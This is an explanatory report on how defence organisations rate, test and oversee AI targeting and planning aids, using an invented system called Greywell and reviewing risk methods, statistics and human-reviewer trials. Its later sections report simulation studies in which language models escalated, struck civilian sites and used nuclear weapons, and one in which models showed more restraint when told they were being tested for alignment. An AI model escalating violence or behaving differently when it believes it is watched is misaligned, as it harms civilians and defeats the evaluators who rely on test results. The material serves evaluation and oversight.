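The workshop's organisers divided military AI into eight contexts and left out command because it overlapped with the others. They admitted that this choice was controversial, given significant evidence that AI would affect command more than any other function.

One of the method's three tools is a checklist, in which the team describes the military context, the decisions the AI supports, how the AI works with human operators and resists misuse, and which ethical frameworks apply. The team must also employ subject experts and use suitable verification and validation.

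The second tool, a risk matrix, has a row for each project activity and columns for the ethical issue, the risk, the actions, a timeline, the outcome, the person responsible and the current status. The risk column records the danger "to the project objectives" if the team ignores the issue. Despite the tool's name, it doesn't combine impact with likelihood. In the worked example, unjust bias in an algorithm rates "High", and the listed benefit of fixing it is a lower risk to the project, for instance because stakeholders become more willing to support it. A team could therefore record a low risk for a harm that kills civilians but doesn't delay the contract.

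For larger programmes above "a certain threshold" of ethical risk, the contractor would write a Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan (LEAPP). Under the draft, the plan must describe the decisions the AI makes or supports, its protections against misuse, the legal and ethical experts involved, the milestones for legal and ethical tests, and the supervision of subcontractors. Devitt and colleagues do not specify the threshold, so a project manager cannot tell from the method when a LEAPP is necessary.

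The matrix has had at least some practical use. *A method for ethical AI in Defence* (2022), a separate case study with almost the same title, describes Athena AI, a decision-support tool meant to improve compliance with international humanitarian law. Its team wrote a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which they review every six months. At every project milestone, the team also revisits the risk matrix to check which risks they have reduced, closed through design choices, or still need to monitor.

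### What the trial on a tactical command system found

Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan (2022) conducted the first formal trial of the method, reported in *Case Study*. They applied it to an imagined command system modelled on Allied IMPACT, a research prototype that Australia, Canada, the UK and the US built together. In a 2018 exercise, one operator used the prototype to manage 17 uncrewed vehicles. Each such vehicle usually needs a team of about four, so *Case Study* suggests that a single operator could replace 68 people or more.

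The operator gives the prototype a mission by choosing a "play", such as searching an area, and the software proposes vehicles and a plan. Another module leads the operator through nine steps that must be completed before releasing a weapon. Gaetjens and colleagues imagined a later version that would also monitor the operator's voice and eye movements for signs of overload, then hide less urgent information or take over some tasks.

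Working through the 20 topics exposed awkward questions. If the software hides a report because the operator is busy, and the report turns out to be vital, is the operator still accountable? What if the best response was not on the menu of plays? The trial also raised doubts about a tool that checks plans against policy, because the operator may not know how the software resolved a conflict between two policies.

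Gaetjens and colleagues identified three policy gaps across Australian defence. They wanted rules on when operators and commanders are responsible for decisions made by or with AI, education and training to match that responsibility, and a policy on how Defence collects and uses data for AI. They had no time to check thoroughly and acknowledged that policies on some of these points might already exist, so the gaps are better read as questions for Defence than as proof that it had no rules.

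The trial is weak evidence that the method works. It had one full-time post for about three months, and one of its three authors had also led work on the method. The team, the first to apply the method formally, used parts of the checklist but not the risk matrix or the LEAPP. It found that 20 topics were too many to treat equally and proposed a kind of rating that the method lacked, scoring each topic from 1 (irrelevant or minimal risk) to 3 (a significant risk to address before deployment).

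Current Australian policy, set out in the Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025), requires controls in proportion to the likely consequences. It also requires an identifiable official to document and accept each system's risks and limits. That partly answers the trial's question about accountability. But the policy has no table that requires more senior approval as the risk grows, and its list of related documents omits the 2020 method.

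### The US toolkit, and whether it is still in use

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced its Responsible AI Toolkit on 14 November 2023, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Defense Releases AI Toolkit* (2023). Its core is an assessment called SHIELD, which has six sequential activities, starting with "Set Foundations". CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* lists more than 70 tools for reducing risks, most of them open-source industry software, and lets users trace each element of the toolkit back to the Pentagon's ethical principles. According to CDAO's *DAGR SHIELD and the DoD RAI Toolkit*, the designers wanted something light because existing assessments can overwhelm a small team. The American toolkit helps a team find risks and choose remedies, whereas under JSP 936 the risk rating determines who must approve.

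It is unclear whether anyone still uses the toolkit. The CDAO launched a version for generative AI in December 2024, and the slides in *Johnson Keynote* (Johnson, 2025) show that the Pentagon's head of responsible AI was still presenting the toolkit and further features for it in September 2025. No public evidence since then shows whether the Pentagon has kept or withdrawn it.

The office behind the toolkit has changed a great deal. It moved under the research and engineering chief in August 2025, according to Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). A January 2026 strategy memo, quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, ordered the office to align all existing AI policy guidance with the new strategy. By May the office had refocused on carrying out that strategy, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026).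 On 18 November it became the Super Intelligence Office, as Soldier Systems' *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reported. A supplier should ask its contracting officer before relying on the toolkit.

### Rating Greywell

Greywell needs a separate rating for each use. The ratings below are invented, but the approvers follow the British table.

| Use | Harm to rate | Impact | Likelihood if safeguards work | Rating | Approver |
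|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brigade ranks objects for analysts | A launcher ranks too low and fires on friendly troops | High | Low: analysts have a separate drone feed | Moderate | Army |
| Corps ranks nominations for planned attacks | An attack kills civilians in a mislabelled vehicle | Very high | Low: reviewers have 20 minutes | Major | Defence-level committee |
| Corps ranks nominations for troops under fire | The same | Very high | Medium: reviewers have two minutes | Severe | Second Permanent Secretary |
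| Joint headquarters compares courses of action | Ministers never see the plan that would kill the fewest civilians | Extreme | Medium: planners have no other casualty estimate | Severe | Second Permanent Secretary, or ministers by exception |

The object detector is the same in every row. The two corps rows also have the same reviewers and differ only in how much time those reviewers have. Because of that difference, the corps cannot use its approval for planned attacks to cover urgent ones.

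The brigade's Moderate rating also holds only if an analyst looks at each label before anyone acts on it. If the corps starts importing those labels directly as nominations, the Army's approval no longer covers what Greywell does, even though nobody has changed its code.

### How far to trust a rating

Likelihood is the least reliable part of the rating. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) sets out the scale in the US military safety standard MIL-STD-882E, where the top level means "likely to occur often in the life of an item". NASA attaches percentages, so "near certainty" means more than 80 percent. Engineers can often check such estimates against failure records, but nobody has a record of how often ministers miss the least deadly plan because a supply database was out of date. A team that rates this "unlikely" may only mean that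 it has never seen it happen. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) similarly criticises ethical risk assessment in general for often being a one-off exercise that relies on subjective judgement.

A rough estimate can still be useful because it only has to sort projects into a few approval levels. Its accuracy matters most near the line between Moderate and Major, where a slightly more optimistic estimate keeps the approval decision within the Army. A team that cannot defend its estimate should take the higher rating until it has a better one from testing.

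A more serious weakness of residual ratings is that, by definition, they assume safeguards will work as required, even if no one has tested them. Suppose four of the corps's 200 daily nominations are wrong. If reviewers catch 90 percent of the errors, as Greywell's requirements specify, 12 wrong nominations get past them in 30 days. If they catch half, 60 do. Approvers should therefore see the inherent rating too, along with the evidence for each safeguard that lowers it.

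Teams also have a reason to rate the risk low, because a lower rating means a shorter route to approval. A rating that is too low also keeps the file away from the senior people most likely to question it. The assessor can be very close to the product. In the case of NOVA, the supplier issued the ethics assurance statement for its own platform and drafted it with the platform's help, though a named person reviewed and signed it. The stakes are lower for training software than for targeting, and the statement is not a ministry approval.

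The usual reply is independent review. In AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, the institute's Heidy Khlaaf calls independent assessment a core requirement for military and safety-critical systems. JSP 936 recommends but does not require an ethics manager and an independent ethics assurance mechanism for large projects and those with significant ethical risk. A small project may avoid both by rating its own risk as low. Reviewers are also scarce. The UK Ministry of Defence found that a shortage of qualified people was the most significant challenge across its organisations. Outside review of a sample of Minor and Moderate ratings would need fewer experts than reviewing everything, and would give teams a reason to be careful.

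The other response is to re-rate the risk at each change, which JSP 936 requires for material changes. Someone must first notice the change and judge it material. That is easy when the corps asks to use Greywell for troops under fire, but harder when reviewers who took 20 minutes per nomination in the first month take five in the sixth, without any new software or orders. A project can set triggers for re-rating in advance, such as a new headquarters, a new destination for the output, a model update or a median review time below 15 minutes. The corps already logs review times, so checking the last of these would take almost no extra work.

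## Testing what the AI produces

A risk rating depends on an estimate of how often Greywell is wrong, and a test can replace that estimate with a measurement. Testers need cases that are new to the software and correct answers to compare with its output. They can get both for object recognition, with effort. There is often no correct answer to compare with advice about plans, so testers have to measure something else.

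### Building the test

The UK Ministry of Defence recommends, in the verification clauses of its directive JSP 936, collecting verification data separately from the training data where possible, because otherwise the test can be too easy. If developers film one convoy for an hour and set aside every tenth frame for testing, those frames show the same trucks in the same light as the training pictures, and a model that has memorised the trucks will score well. Pictures taken in another district and another month are a fairer test.

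Verification data should cover the whole operational design domain, with cases inside, at and beyond its limits. The AI does not need to give correct answers beyond those limits, but the team must demonstrate that it behaves safely there. The table applies this to Greywell, with invented pass marks.

| Kind of case | Example | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the conditions of use | Summer farmland, seen by a sensor the developers tested | At most 2% of civilian vehicles labelled military |
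| At the edge | Dusk, light snow, the lowest approved image resolution | The same limit, reported separately |
| Beyond them | Deep snow, desert, an unfamiliar sensor | A warning on at least 95% of images |
| After an update | All the old cases, plus new ones for the change the developers intended | No old result gets worse without an explanation |
| Source data | A three-day-old report of civilians; one report that arrives by two routes | Greywell displays the report's age and counts it once |

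Reporting results for easy cases and cases at the edge separately matters because an average can hide a high error rate in one group. If Greywell gets 9 of 900 easy cases and 11 of 100 cases at the edge wrong, its overall error rate is 2%, but its error rate at the edge is 11%.

The verification team reruns the old cases after every update to check for catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses an old ability during retraining. For example, after developers teach Greywell to recognise a new rocket launcher, it may start confusing launchers with horse trailers. The team also needs fresh cases, because if developers learn which old cases failed and adjust the model until those pass, the cases have in effect become training data.

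JSP 936 requires a record that traces data from collection to input into the AI. With that record, a tester can plant a stale or duplicated report and see what Greywell does with it. A stale report is dangerous because the civilians may have moved. If two units forward the same mistaken sighting, it can look like two independent sightings.

Teams should also supply evidence that they tested enough, such as how much of the operational design domain their test cases covered. The verification clauses set no minimum number of cases, so each team has to work out how many it needs.

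### How many cases are enough

Suppose testers check 1,000 independent Greywell nominations against known answers and find 20 wrong. The observed error rate is 2%, but another 1,000 nominations would probably give a different count. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty: if testers repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true rate. The Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions, gives the two ends as

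(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.02 and n = 1,000, the interval runs from about 1.3% to 3.1%. At 200 nominations a day, the corps should therefore plan for anything from 78 to 184 wrong nominations in 30 days.

This also affects what counts as a pass. If the limit is 2%, a result of exactly 20 errors meets it, although the true rate could be 3%. By the same formula, the upper end of the interval is below 2% only if the testers find 11 errors or fewer.

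An AI system can get a perfect test score and still make errors in use. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 1,000 cases without an error show only that the rate is probably below 0.3%. The corps could still receive 18 wrong nominations a month. To show a rate below one in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 cases without an error, which is 150 days of the corps's nominations. If they find one error, they need about 47,000 cases in total.

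Rare objects make the problem worse. A test set of 1,000 vehicles might include 30 ambulances. If Greywell labels all 30 correctly, its error rate on ambulances could still be almost 10%. Results for the other 970 vehicles don't reduce that uncertainty.

These figures assume independent cases. Nominations from one drone flight share the same weather, camera angle and often the same vehicles, so their errors tend to occur together. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each group and ρ measures how alike the cases within a group are. With 50 flights, 20 nominations from each and ρ = 0.2, the 1,000 cases give about as much information as 208 independent ones. The interval then widens to roughly 0.8% to 4.9%.

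Testers who only check nominations will also miss the launchers that Greywell failed to nominate. To count those, they need scenes in which they know where every launcher is.

### Why war rarely supplies such cases

On a training range, the organisers know where every launcher is because they put it there, but in war an analyst may never learn whether a nomination was right. An attack can destroy the evidence, and the parties may disagree about who died, as they did after the Barisha raid. If a reviewer rejects a nomination, usually nobody checks whether it was correct. The nominations that can be scored are therefore a biased sample, made up mostly of those that reviewers accepted.

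The enemy also changes the cases the AI has to classify. Ogîgău-Neamțiu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of military decision-making, points out that capable adversaries deliberately break their patterns once these become apparent. An army that learns how Greywell recognises launchers will disguise them as something else. One successful disguise can cause hundreds of errors, so last month's error rate no longer applies.

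Testers know the correct answers for staged cases, but those cases may not represent the war. Cases from the war do, at least for a while, but their correct answers are often unknown. The corps can establish some of those answers by investigating a random sample of real nominations, including rejected ones. Testers would learn more about the current error rate from fifty thorough investigations than from thousands of old pictures, though the confidence interval would be wide.

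### Limits on scope, data and use

If some uses of AI cannot be tested properly, one response is to forbid them. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) argues for limits of this kind. The title alludes to King Croesus, who attacked Persia after an oracle told him he would destroy a great empire, and destroyed his own.

Their main concern is scope. They want a defined set of tasks for which someone has tested the system, and they warn about four ways of going beyond it:

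- **A change of context.** A model that finds flooded buildings in Houston may fail in Germany, and models of shopping and traffic began to fail in 2020 when the pandemic changed people's habits.
- **Prediction.** Even weather forecasts, which rest on known physics and abundant measurements, are reliable for only about a week, and the paper cites research showing that few tactical or operational models have ever had adequate validation unless they rest on physics.
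- **Open-ended tools.** Some vendors have demonstrated a chatbot that finds enemy units, analyses intelligence, drafts plans and sends commands to vehicles. Nobody can test every task a user might think of, and a conversational style encourages people to try more of them.
- **Uncertainty that no data can remove.** A thousand coin flips can establish that a coin is fair, but they don't reveal the next flip. An enemy's next move has some of the same character.

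Probasco and colleagues tell commanders to ask how people collected the data, how often they update it, and whether it supports the system's conclusions. Greywell's joint headquarters would fail that check if it compared plans using last month's supply figures. Probasco and colleagues also ask whether operators understand the output, and answering that requires a test with real staff.

The argument about open-ended tools has held up least well, because language models are far more capable than they were in 2024, and a staff facing a new problem may gain more from one flexible tool than from ten narrow ones. But it is still just as hard to test an unlimited list of tasks. A reasonable compromise is to let staff use a general model freely for drafting and searching, but allow only the output of a short list of tested tasks into a targeting file.

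### What language models choose in simulated wars

If Greywell's supplier used a language model to compare plans, the joint headquarters would want to know how such models behave in a crisis. In an early study from 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make military and diplomatic decisions for imaginary nations. All of them escalated to some degree, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. Those models are now obsolete, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a 2025 follow-up by Xu and colleagues that found similar results in 12 newer models.

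*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted the 2024 design to measure legal and moral risk. Each simulation had six nations, all run by the same model, and lasted 14 turns. On each turn, a nation could choose three of 30 actions. These ranged from diplomacy to attacks on military sites, "dual-use" sites such as power stations, and purely civilian sites such as hospitals. Drinkall ran 30 simulations per model, with 10 set in each of the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

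| Model | Simulations with any attack on a civilian site | Civilian attacks per simulation (95% interval) | Dual-use attacks per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 67% | 3.47 (2.03–4.91) | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 (0.41–2.59) | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 17% | 0.90 (0.11–1.69) | 14.77 |

Region made little difference to attacks on civilian sites. Expected civilian deaths per attack on a dual-use or civilian target rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so a test that stops after one question could miss the worst behaviour.

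The choice of model clearly mattered, but the rates are uncertain. Fifteen of the 30 available actions were attacks, which may have encouraged the models to attack. The casualty figures came from only three historical incidents for each type of target, and Drinkall did not compare the models with human officers. The sample was also small. Gemini's 17% represents five of 30 simulations, with a Wilson interval of about 7% to 34%.

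In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 136 situations from wars since 1945, removed the names, and asked nine models what to do. Three experts in military law wrote checklists for scoring the answers. Where a legal constraint applied, the models complied with it 31% to 92% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 complied most often, and a small Llama model meant for portable hardware complied least often. Models that refused more questions did not necessarily comply better when they answered. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18% of the scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8%, but Claude had the higher compliance score.

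The most useful result for a buyer is that compressing a model can make it much less likely to comply with the law. Engineers can compress a model to run on a laptop by storing its numerical weights less precisely. When Li and colleagues did this to the small Llama model, its legal compliance fell from 31% to 7.5%. A supplier's demonstration of the full model in a data centre therefore doesn't show how the compressed version will behave in a brigade's vehicle. This is a good reason for JSP 936's requirement that teams analyse and mitigate any differences between the test environment and the operational one.

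### Nuclear crises and deadlines

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in charge of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Both sides acted simultaneously on each turn. Each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. A random accident sometimes replaced the chosen action with a more extreme one.

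Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. The models could also choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minor one to complete surrender, but they never chose one. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated an already extreme choice.

GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. Payne concludes that evaluators should vary the time frame as well as the scenario and the opponent. The games can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the scenario, because the deadlines came with particular scenarios. Each model also played a leader only 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself, so one result changes its percentage across all games by about seven points.

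A staff could use the idea without trusting the exact numbers. Testers can have Greywell rank the same plans twice, changing only the time to decide from a week to an hour. If the ranking changes, planners need to know before they use Greywell in a real emergency.

### Scoring advice that has no right answer

If an AI identifies a vehicle as an ambulance, testers can check whether it is one. A plan the AI produces is much harder to grade, because a careful plan can fail through bad luck and a reckless one can succeed. Nobody finds out what would have happened under the alternatives, and experts may disagree about which plan was best even after the war. Testers therefore use substitutes for a correct answer, mainly expert panels, exercises and consistency checks.

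Expert panels can judge whether a plan is sensible and lawful, but they are slow and expensive. Li and colleagues had experts write the checklists and used three language models to mark the answers. This makes it possible to mark thousands of answers, but the three models were also among the nine being tested. A checklist can also make proportionality look more settled than it is.

The marking procedure can change the result. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, compared ways of umpiring 378 actions in a scripted exercise about a cyber incident. An AI judge set how difficult each action was, and a die roll then decided whether it succeeded. With the die rolls fixed, running the same judge again changed 3% to 6% of outcomes when the judge could only adjust a difficulty number from a rulebook, and 14% to 16% when it set the number on its own. A panel of four AI judges reversed 40 of the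 rulebook's results, but the total number of successes changed by only eight, so the overall success rate did not show most of the disagreement.

Epstein did not test which rulings were right and has not yet shown that the same pattern holds when judges grade AI work. Still, the remedies take little effort. Panel members can score plans separately and reveal their scores at the same time, so that a general's score doesn't influence a captain's. The testers then report the median and the spread, not just an average.

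**Exercises** show how advice develops as events unfold. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compares six models with American university students who had received the same briefings and options in four crisis exercises. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round, but only 16% to 33% of the time in the second. A one-round test would therefore have overstated how closely the models matched the students. Agreement with students doesn't show whether the advice is good, however. An exercise with experienced officers would be more relevant, though a headquarters can run only a few of them a year.

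**Consistency checks** need no experts. Testers ask the same question several times, shuffle the options or change a detail that should not matter. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used this method with eight models, which answered 9,514 prompts five times each, for a total of about 380,000 responses. On questions about nuclear escalation, all five answers agreed for only 43% of prompts. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

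An unstable answer is a poor basis for a decision, but a stable one can also be bad. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, yet it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers. Some changes in an answer are also reasonable. Across the eight models, the share of nuclear options was 31% when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. This gap might reflect bias or real differences in doctrine, and the benchmark cannot distinguish between them. Testers have to decide beforehand which facts should affect the advice.

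For Greywell, it makes sense to test consistency first because a failure takes little effort to find. If the joint headquarters runs one comparison 20 times and the preferred plan changes in six of those runs, there is no point convening a panel of generals to judge that plan. If the ranking is stable, the panel can examine whether it is sound, and an exercise can show whether it still holds as events unfold.

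### Does a simulation predict behaviour in a real headquarters?

The strongest reason to doubt test results comes from *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026). Twenty models rated their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100, given forecasts of success, domestic support, civilian and military victims, and economic cost. Chupilkin then repeated every question with one extra sentence: "You are tested for alignment with human values". Willingness fell in all 20 models, and the average dropped from 20.7 to 7.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating fell from 26.8 to almost zero.

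The sentence also changed which factor most affected the models' answers. The probability of success had the largest effect for 17 models without the sentence, but civilian victims had the largest effect for 12 when it was included. Most of that shift came from models giving less weight to success and domestic support, and the weight given to civilian victims did not clearly increase across models. Chupilkin does not claim that the models were deceiving anyone. But if a model recognises a test, the tester may record more restraint than the model will show when a commander uses it.

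There are more ordinary reasons for doubt. The simulated models mostly chose from fixed menus and played heads of state, whereas Greywell would advise a planner who can ask questions and refuse the advice. A deployed system also has its own instructions, documents and tools, and Jensen and colleagues say each such system needs its own evaluation. Ogîgău-Neamțiu gives a parallel: software that learned to win simulated dogfights might depend on perfect sensor data, which no real aircraft has.

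However, studies with different models and designs have repeatedly found that models escalate, that their choices depend on how the question is framed, and that different models choose differently in the same situation. Military products often contain these same commercial models. Drinkall chose models from companies with Pentagon contracts and argues that retraining may not remove the models' tendencies, because it is hard to make a model unlearn something. Armed forces also train human commanders with simulations, and few people consider those exercises worthless just because no lives are at stake.

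Both sides have a point, because a bad result in a simulation is more informative than a good one. If a model recommends bombing a hospital even once, the buyer knows it can do so and should find out why before going further. If it never does so in 30 runs, its true rate could still be about 10% by the 3/n rule, even if the simulation were a perfect copy of the headquarters. Simulations are therefore good for rejecting models and finding out what to test next, but their percentages should not go into a risk rating as if they were forecasts.

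Testers would get better evidence by running Greywell, in its final configuration, on the joint headquarters' real planning files for several weeks while the staff plan without seeing its output. They could remove any wording that reveals a test, then run a sample of the same files with that wording restored. A large difference between the two sets of results would mean that the earlier scores were too high. Even if the difference were small, the test would not show how Greywell would perform in war, because peacetime files contain no enemy trying to mislead it.

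## Testing commanders and staff as they work with the AI

The corps can estimate how many wrong nominations to expect by testing Greywell's output. How many of those lead to an attack depends on the people who review them. The US military says people still decide. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", Admiral Cooper wrote in March 2026, in a post that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions", KTVZ reported.

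Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 doubted that this is enough. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports their warning that human approval may not ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses from rights groups, research institutes and a university, and none from the Pentagon. Both official statements predate the hearing, so they represent the military's standing position rather than a reply to the testimony.

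The officials and the witnesses could all be right, because a commander can make the final decision and still approve almost everything. Each headquarters can test whether this happens there.

### What a reviewer needs in order to refuse

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights addressed the same problem in a September 2026 report on AI regulation, which was not specifically about the military. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, summarises the committee's view that a reviewer must be informed and independent enough to reach a judgement that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that judgement in the time available.

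Suppose Greywell nominates the tractor towing irrigation pipes. Four reviewers could each approve it for a different reason, and the log would record a human approval in every case. One has two minutes and may never open the second image. Another has an hour but only Greywell's cropped picture, with nothing to compare it to. A third has the full drone footage but has never seen irrigation equipment. A fourth recognises the tractor but keeps quiet because the chief of targeting overruled the last three refusals.

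Even a reviewer with time, information, skill and authority will miss some errors. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute sees little reason to think that people who double-check AI can catch every mistake, and concludes that a human in the loop "is not always a meaningful mitigation". The corps therefore needs to know what share of the AI's errors its reviewers catch.

### Trusting the machine too much or too little

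Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, such as by approving the tractor. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, such as by ignoring a launcher plainly visible on the drone feed but missing from Greywell's list.

The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when they have evidence that it is more reliable than the alternatives. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. By its account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected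 that output.

Simply telling reviewers to be more sceptical can therefore backfire. They may reject more tractors as targets, but they may also reject more launchers, or dismiss a correct warning that a target is a hospital.

### What the experiments found

The largest study of the general public is Horowitz and Kahn's, run in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary from its wing taper, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds they did ten trials, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden. After answering, most received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomised whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing. Automation bias varied with participants'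 background in AI in a pattern resembling the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are especially overconfident.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with the 702 members of the public in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Their main analysis used the easier trials, in which participants could check the AI's advice by eye. Across all of these trials, including those in which the advice was right, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%. For trials with wrong advice only, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets (95% interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the comparison group (15.0% to 21.3%), after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

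The study also reports nearly equal rates of algorithm aversion, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public, and concludes that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. This result is less secure because the analysis seems to include trials in which the AI's answer matched the participant's own. The 702 members of the public had five easy trials each, and about 45% of trials came with AI advice. That makes about 1,580 trials, close to the 1,592 used in the analysis. If matching trials were included, someone who was right from the start, saw the AI agree and changed nothing would count as averse. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

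*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes a trial that used a task closer to combat. In it, 81 Australian trainee officers each watched 12 video clips in which a stranger appeared near friendly soldiers, and decided whether to shoot. Some clips had labels like those of a vision AI, either correct or incorrect, and others had none. The labels made no statistically significant difference. In one series of clips, participants made more wrong decisions when the stranger carried a camera than when he carried a rifle, so there were errors that a correct label could have prevented. The researchers had warned participants that labels might be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them. With 81 people, the trial could also have missed a moderate effect.

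For the newest trial, reported in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting tool and ran two experiments with 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky summarises the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information closed the gap, and the team found no evidence of automation bias.

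Together, these experiments are evidence against the common assumption that soldiers will automatically defer to a machine. They are weaker evidence about how a corps would behave in its third week of fighting, for two reasons.

First, participants in the aircraft task had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's. A corps reviewer normally sees the nomination first, and it is harder to form an independent view of a vehicle that already has a yellow box around it.

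The second is how often the advice was wrong. In the aircraft task it was wrong about half the time, so participants had good reason to stay alert. If 2% of Greywell's nominations are wrong, a reviewer sees on average 49 correct ones for each wrong one. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. As software improves, people may therefore find its remaining errors harder to catch.

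### Running a seeded-error trial

A corps can plant errors among Greywell's outputs and measure its own reviewers' error rate, rather than use one measured in cadets looking at aircraft. Such a seeded-error trial needs some care.

1. **Write realistic errors.** The best source is mistakes that Greywell has really made, such as the tractor, a three-day-old report of civilians, or one sighting that arrives by two routes. Some seeds should be omissions. Testers can delete a launcher from the list and leave it visible on the drone feed.
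2. **Keep them rare.** If a quarter of the nominations are wrong, reviewers will notice and become more careful than usual. Two seeds a day among 200 nominations give 50 in 25 days and raise the error rate only from about 2% to 3%.
3. **Make sure nobody attacks them.** An exercise is the safest setting. If the corps seeds live work, an officer outside the review cell should hold the list, and ordinary code should stop a seeded file from leaving the cell even if every reviewer approves it.
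4. **Count wrong refusals too.** A reviewer who rejects everything catches every seeded error. Testers also need nominations that they know to be correct.
5. **Record how reviewers decided.** The log should show the time they spent, which sources they opened and the reason they gave. A file can stay open while its reviewer is at lunch, so time alone proves little. But if a reviewer approved a file in 40 seconds without opening the second image, nobody checked that image.

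Suppose the corps's reviewers catch 40 of 50 seeded errors, or 80%. The 95% interval, by the Wilson formula, is about 67% to 89%. Greywell required at least 90%, so the reviewers have failed, and bad luck is an unlikely explanation. With four wrong nominations a day, they would miss 24 in 30 days, compared with the 12 assumed in the risk rating. The true interval is probably somewhat wider, because the same few people reviewed all 50 errors, but the corps has enough evidence to redo the rating.

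The ten misses are also worth reading one by one. If eight of them involved old reports of civilians, the corps may need to display the age of each report more prominently. If one reviewer was responsible for eight of them, that reviewer needs more training.

Testers should then repeat the trial in worse conditions. They can compare the first hour of a shift with the eleventh, or a normal day with one when the list doubles and a general is waiting for the result. If reviewers catch 23 of 25 seeded errors in the first hour and 14 of 25 in the eleventh, the drop is unlikely to be chance, and shorter shifts may help more than another software update. To test how rank affects reviewers, testers can have a senior officer approve a seeded error first, then count how many junior reviewers object.

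Existing exercises could include such trials. Military Times (2025) described a four-day US Air Force experiment in which AI software developed under the Maven Smart System gave targeting teams real-time recommendations. The stated aims were to speed up decisions and reduce people's workload. Adding a few dozen seeded errors to a similar exercise would show whether the faster teams still caught mistakes.

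### Comparing people, the AI, and both together

To find out whether the corps is better off with Greywell, testers need more than a catch rate. They need to compare three sets of decisions on files with known answers: Greywell's own, those of reviewers working without it, and those of reviewers working with it. No reviewer should see the same file twice. Here are invented results for 100 harmless vehicles and 100 launchers.

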